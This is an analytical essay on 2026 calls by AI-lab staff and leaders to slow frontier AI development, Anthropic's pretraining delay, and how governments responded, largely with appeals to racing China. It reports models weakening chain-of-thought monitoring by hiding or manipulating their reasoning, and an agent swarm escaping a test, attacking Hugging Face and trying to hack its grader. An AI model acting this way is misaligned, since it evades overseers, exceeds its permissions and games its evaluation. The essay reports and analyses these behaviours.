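
In July 2026 many of the same people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for a way to slow down. According to the statement, AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and there is a real risk that AI will then improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control it. The signatories write that society may need more time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to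 "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

On 28 July, the day of publication, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026) recorded 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A day later, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. The total later reached 1,386, including founders of DeepMind (Legg), OpenAI (Sutskever and Zaremba) and Anthropic (Amodei and several colleagues).

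Defenders of AI warnings can fairly count this in their favour, because people across competing firms believed the warning and asked for restraint. The request was modest. Fortune (2026) describes it as a call for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, so a person could sign it and still train a bigger model. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He signed partly to help make it common knowledge that such arrangements might be needed, which matters in a trust dilemma.

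Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that no lab can slow down alone. That would be true in either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, and signatures can't show which one the companies face. In a trust dilemma they mainly need a way to check on one another, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need penalties.

### Six weeks

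On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January. He explained that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He will extend the delay if he is disappointed with progress on safety, as reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

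Anthropic was therefore giving up some of its lead for safety, as people who want careful developers in front have always said such developers would. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

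Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to achieve more. He estimates that if it applied throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little by waiting, because the previous AI model is only slightly worse.

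These numbers come from a model of events that have not happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain such estimates are. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, the company could stop work for half the year and still match its earlier pace. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the announcement, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

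Lifland would prefer that the companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have the companies resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing the race. He and Amodei both fear misalignment and want to stay ahead of China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, while Lifland thinks that would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China allows.

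Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had also stopped, for two weeks in the summer, after the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and he wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious controls in place. Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

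### The charge of advertising

Many critics doubt that the companies mean their warnings. When Anthropic floated a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he did not think the call was genuine. A warning that no technology has ever mattered more also gives investors a reason to buy. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026.

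The timing proves little, since AI companies raise money so often that almost any essay will come shortly before a funding round. The effect on investors is more plausible, and it could occur without anyone lying. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The news report gives no reason for the rise, which may be unrelated to the announcement, but investors plainly did not punish Anthropic for slowing down.

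David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the claim that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic (openparliament.ca). He is right about the history, since Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might eventually take control. Krueger allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thinks they are mostly desperate people who are a few years from building something that scares them. He says they want somebody to step in and defuse the race but wrongly believe that nobody can. He also mentions their desire to make a great deal of money.

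A company can use an old fear as advertising, so Krueger's reply does not clear any particular company of doing so. The private emails are better evidence of what the founders believed. Altman's proposal of May 2015 is weak evidence of sincerity, because he was pitching to Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI. But Musk was not pitching anything when he told Brockman how much DeepMind was upsetting him. He seems to have believed what he said about the danger, and in the same email he told Brockman to offer researchers more money.

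## How governments and the public answered warnings of lost control

In September 2026 people building the most powerful AI systems told the public that they did not yet know how to control the systems that would come next. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, but this time they also backed slowing development, which gave governments a definite proposal to answer. The governments' replies come closest to testing how officials respond to a misalignment warning. Many American officials replied by talking about China, which had dominated their thinking about AI for two years.

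### Washington before the warnings

In November 2024, a commission called for a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. The commission treated AGI as something for one country to get before another did.

Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a warning about misalignment, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him in May 2025 whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. His answer depended on doubting that China would stop, not on dismissing the danger. In a trust dilemma, that doubt is a good reason to race if it is well founded.

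Two months later, in 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan for beating China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes it as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. But in the plan the White House also acknowledged that developers understand little of what goes on inside their most advanced systems, and it proposed research on how to interpret and control them.

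### Was China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence came mainly from the United States. American companies found the story useful. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

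China's own policy gives the argument some support. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely factories, hospitals and public services should use AI, and had little to do with building a superintelligence first. The first edition of the country's AI safety framework, from September 2024, had also listed the possibility of AI one day copying itself and trying to seize control from people. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

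There is evidence on the other side too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Since 2017, well before most American politicians had heard of AGI, China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

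These facts are compatible if Beijing mainly wants AI for its economy and army while some Chinese companies want superintelligence. In that case, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the government's plans, but an American official could still worry, because a superintelligence built by Alibaba would be in China whatever Beijing had intended. Public documents also cannot rule out a secret programme. The Allies had the same difficulty with Germany and assumed the worst for years.

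Whether officials checked the story matters more than where it came from. Intelligence and negotiation could have helped to resolve Vance's doubt about China, but by September 2026 many American officials were treating the question as settled.

### Six days in September

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the first of the warnings, appeared on 6 September. Pachocki was OpenAI's chief scientist and knew its systems as well as anyone. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

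Pachocki gave technical reasons. Good behaviour in training proves little about how a model will act in new situations, so OpenAI's main safeguard is to read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This works best if training never rewards or punishes the reasoning, because the model then has no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reported that the safeguard was getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

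Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also asked governments to make international coordination a top priority. The essay does not mention China, so it is a much purer warning about misalignment than most of the famous ones. But Pachocki thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI. He also said OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

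On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

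More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024, and about a million for one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026. Although the argument had hardly changed, Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more ready to hear it because people had turned against data centres, and that a post can also spread because it is already spreading. The number of views is therefore weak evidence of how many people Coxon persuaded.

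The most influential warning came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slower pace across the industry. He had thought such proposals made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face.

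The agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage, and feared that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
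2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours with Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and he promised to admit outside evaluators too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", although *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call.

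Amodei's essay mixed warnings about the technology with warnings about a rival more than Pachocki's did. Its plan was meant to allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that the essay also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling.

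American officials who replied to Anthropic by talking about China were repeating something Anthropic had told them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic the previous December, had called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic had also published two scenarios for 2028 to argue that democracies must lead in AI.

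### Washington's answers

The first reply to cite China came before Amodei's essay. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". What Amodei wrote about China therefore can't be the only reason Americans answer these warnings by pointing to China.

Bessent was treating defeat as no better than extinction. In the illustrative game, that ranking justifies racing against a rival that is certain to race, so the weak point in his reasoning is his certainty that China will race.

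Bessent's reply was also about a pause, while Pachocki and Amodei wanted a slower pace. The difference matters if Chinese developers learn from American models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to benefit from.

In a simple calculation with invented numbers, Bessent's argument holds for a pause but not for a slowdown. Suppose that American AI advances by 12 units a year, while Chinese developers advance by 4 units a year on their own and gain half the gap each year by copying. The gap settles at 16 units, where China also advances by 12 units a year (4 plus half of 16) and is 16 months behind. If the Americans slow to 8 units a year, the gap settles at 8 units, or 12 months. Both countries then advance a third more slowly, and the United States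 has lost four months of its lead. If the Americans stop altogether, the Chinese catch up and then pull ahead by 4 units a year.

President Trump denied the danger. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that America led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as conceding that "we can put guardrails", but complaining about "negative forces" who raised things that would not happen. The next day, in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, he called the fears a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world.

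Trump also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes his claim that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres was making only China happy. This is close to a textbook case of believing in a technology's power but not its danger, because Trump accepted that AI would decide which country came out ahead but rejected the idea that it might escape its owner's control.

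Trump and his allies questioned the speakers' motives. David Sacks, who used to run the administration's AI policy, called Amodei's proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. He wrote that companies frightened by their own models were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks thought the rules would enrich Anthropic, while Trump thought they would ruin it. If Trump was right, the warning should have been more believable, because people rarely lie to win support for rules that would ruin them.

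Sacks had a better case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everybody to slow down. But Karpf wants more regulation and opposes letting the industry regulate itself. A reader can distrust Amodei and still think somebody should control the pace. Sacks also left out the companies' stated reason for wanting rules, which was that a company that slows down alone may lose its place.

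On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The companies told him that same week that self-regulation was not enough. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", though others in Congress had more drastic ideas.

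### Beijing's answers and Europe's

Chinese state media agreed with Sacks that the warning was a trick but disagreed with Trump about who would benefit. On 14 September the state-backed Global Times ran an editorial that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that stirring up fear, confrontation and vicious competition would harm the global governance of AI.

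Trump thought a slowdown would please China because, under the proposal, American companies would go more slowly. Chinese editorial writers thought its purpose was to hold China back, because China would also get fewer chips. Each government focused on the part that seemed to favour its rival, and neither said much about how anyone would control a more capable swarm.

Global Times came closer than Trump did to answering the warning of lost control. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* quotes it as arguing that shutting China out of AI innovation would markedly increase the risk of losing control. A later Global Times article, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), accepted that AI raised legitimate safety concerns but noted that the companies calling for a slowdown were still speeding up their purchases of computing power and their work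 on new models. That is a fair complaint, and many Western critics make it too.

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published by Global Times on 16 September, Chinese experts cite the American argument over slowing down, which had Johnson and Bessent on one side and Amodei on the other. They conclude that both sides want to contain China. A Chinese reader could reasonably agree, because all three insisted on an American lead.

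Some of the Chinese scepticism seems to have been sincere. According to Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the New York Times, Chinese officials regard AI as an ordinary technology that the state can use for national development if it plans carefully. China already requires companies to get official approval before releasing a model to the public. Having watched the Communist Party lock down whole cities during the pandemic, many Chinese people find it almost unthinkable that the party could lose control of a technology. The technology writer Afra Wang asks how anybody could make a party with such a hold on society afraid of something running on a computer. Trump's faith in a strong and smart president is similar.

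Like Johnson, European governments rejected a halt to AI, saying within days that it was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). But after Coxon's resignation, a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of out-of-control models.

| Reply | What it answered | What it ignored |
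|---|---|---|
| Bessent, 8 September: America can't pause because China won't | A pause by one country | A slower pace, or an agreement with China |
| Trump, 13–14 September: whoever wins AI wins, and the fears are a hoax | The claim about power, which he accepted, and the claim about danger, which he denied | Why builders of the systems disagreed with him |
| Sacks, 13 September: companies can slow down by themselves | The companies' motives | The cost of slowing down alone |
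| Global Times, 14 September: a Cold War playbook | The request to deny China chips | The proposal for agreements between governments |
| Johnson, 15 September: no moratorium | A complete stop | The three steps that Amodei proposed |
| European governments, mid-September: halting is not an option | A complete stop | Limits on speed |

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Two influential senators took the claim about extinction seriously. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was working on legislation to pause AI development. Cruz's reaction is more surprising because in 2025 he chaired a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". But a senator who fears superintelligence may still want his own country to build it first, so Cruz's fear did not commit him to any particular policy.

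In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in federal tests, including tests for loss of control. A year later Garekar found that congressional leaders said something should be done but had no firm plans.

The White House changed its tone faster than its policy. Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in late September and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These measures resemble the first of Amodei's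 steps, but the accord did not limit how fast the companies could develop AI.

On the same day, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Researchers had used the term for a machine that might overpower everyone, but the government now also applied it to ordinary office software.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The director spends much of his time on hostile states, so the appointment fits the account of how a warning about humanity becomes a national-security matter. Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management,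 but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

Within about ten weeks, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to accepting that AI needed some management. His condition about China stayed the same. The warnings may have helped change his mind, but so may the congressional elections of 3 November, since voters had become hostile to AI and its data centres. He had also mentioned guardrails as a possibility in September, on the same day he complained about negative forces.

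### Misunderstanding or excuse

Misunderstanding only partly explains the officials' replies, so a clearer warning might not have changed them. Johnson and several European governments did misunderstand, since they rejected a halt when the main proposal was to slow down. But Trump clearly understood that people feared a machine takeover, because he said it would not happen. Bessent and Vance also seem to have understood the problem of control, since they asked what China would do while America dealt with it.

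Other evidence suggests that pointing to China was a convenient way to answer the warnings. Trump had favoured light regulation since January 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight, and he believed that AI was supercharging the economy. He therefore had reason to welcome an argument that made regulation look like surrender. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, also dismissed the risks as overblown.

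The strongest evidence comes from June 2026, when the administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against cyberattacks. The two were then among the most advanced American models, and the ban came in the middle of the supposed race with China. The government that could not pause in September had paused one of its leading companies three months earlier, when the danger was familiar.

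Garekar explains that officials had to use export-control law for the ban because the country had no safety law written for AI. Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from foreigners, not to stop American companies from endangering Americans.

The ban shows that officials were willing to give up some speed for safety, though it covered only one company's models for two weeks, and Bessent might reply that he meant a long pause by the whole industry. In September they disputed whether loss of control was a real enough danger to justify the same sacrifice. Talking about China let them avoid that argument, because if any slowdown means defeat, the technology's danger hardly matters.

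If China made a serious offer to slow down, with inspections, officials who raced only because China would not stop ought to welcome it, while those who used China as an excuse would find another objection. The September agreement on incidents was too modest to reveal which officials were sincere.

### What voters wanted

Polls suggest that the public would accept a slower pace more readily than the president would. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. However, the question combined AI safety with data security and did not mention China.

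The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The question was closer to one about loss of control, though the institute has a strong view about the answer. The Change Research poll of April 2026 did mention China, and most voters polled still preferred stricter rules.

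Voters may have had other reasons for wanting restraint. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from around the time of Coxon's resignation in which 64 per cent thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. In two other surveys, at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre in their own area. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Someone who wants AI to slow down because of an electricity bill may have no opinion about misalignment. If Congress restrains AI for the sake of such voters, people will give the warnings more credit than they deserve.

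Choosing safety is also easy in a survey, because respondents face no consequences for their answers and don't have to explain themselves if China takes the lead. A president would have to explain himself, and he may also value victory more than they do, as a leader in the illustrative game might. Voters and leaders could therefore respond differently to the same warning even if both understood it perfectly. The polls can't show whether voters would stay as calm after a year of speeches about Chinese superintelligence.

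Experiments that give people different warnings at random could partly show how responses to the two kinds differ, but the best-known ones each tested only one kind. GovAI's articles about an arms race with China discussed war but not machines escaping control. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, showed 10,800 people in Britain and the United States headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, but none about rivals. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias.

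A direct test would need four groups. One would read no warning, one would read that China might build superintelligence first, one that people might be unable to control it, and one both warnings. Everyone would then say whether their country should speed up, slow down alone, or slow down if China did too. If opinion is fairly evenly divided, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

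The group that read both warnings would be the most informative, because officials in September 2026 had heard both. If its members answered like the people who had read only about China, fear of China would have outweighed fear of the technology. Including the option of slowing down together is just as important, because without it, people who want an agreement with China would have to choose between racing and giving up the lead, and the survey would count some of them as supporters of a race.
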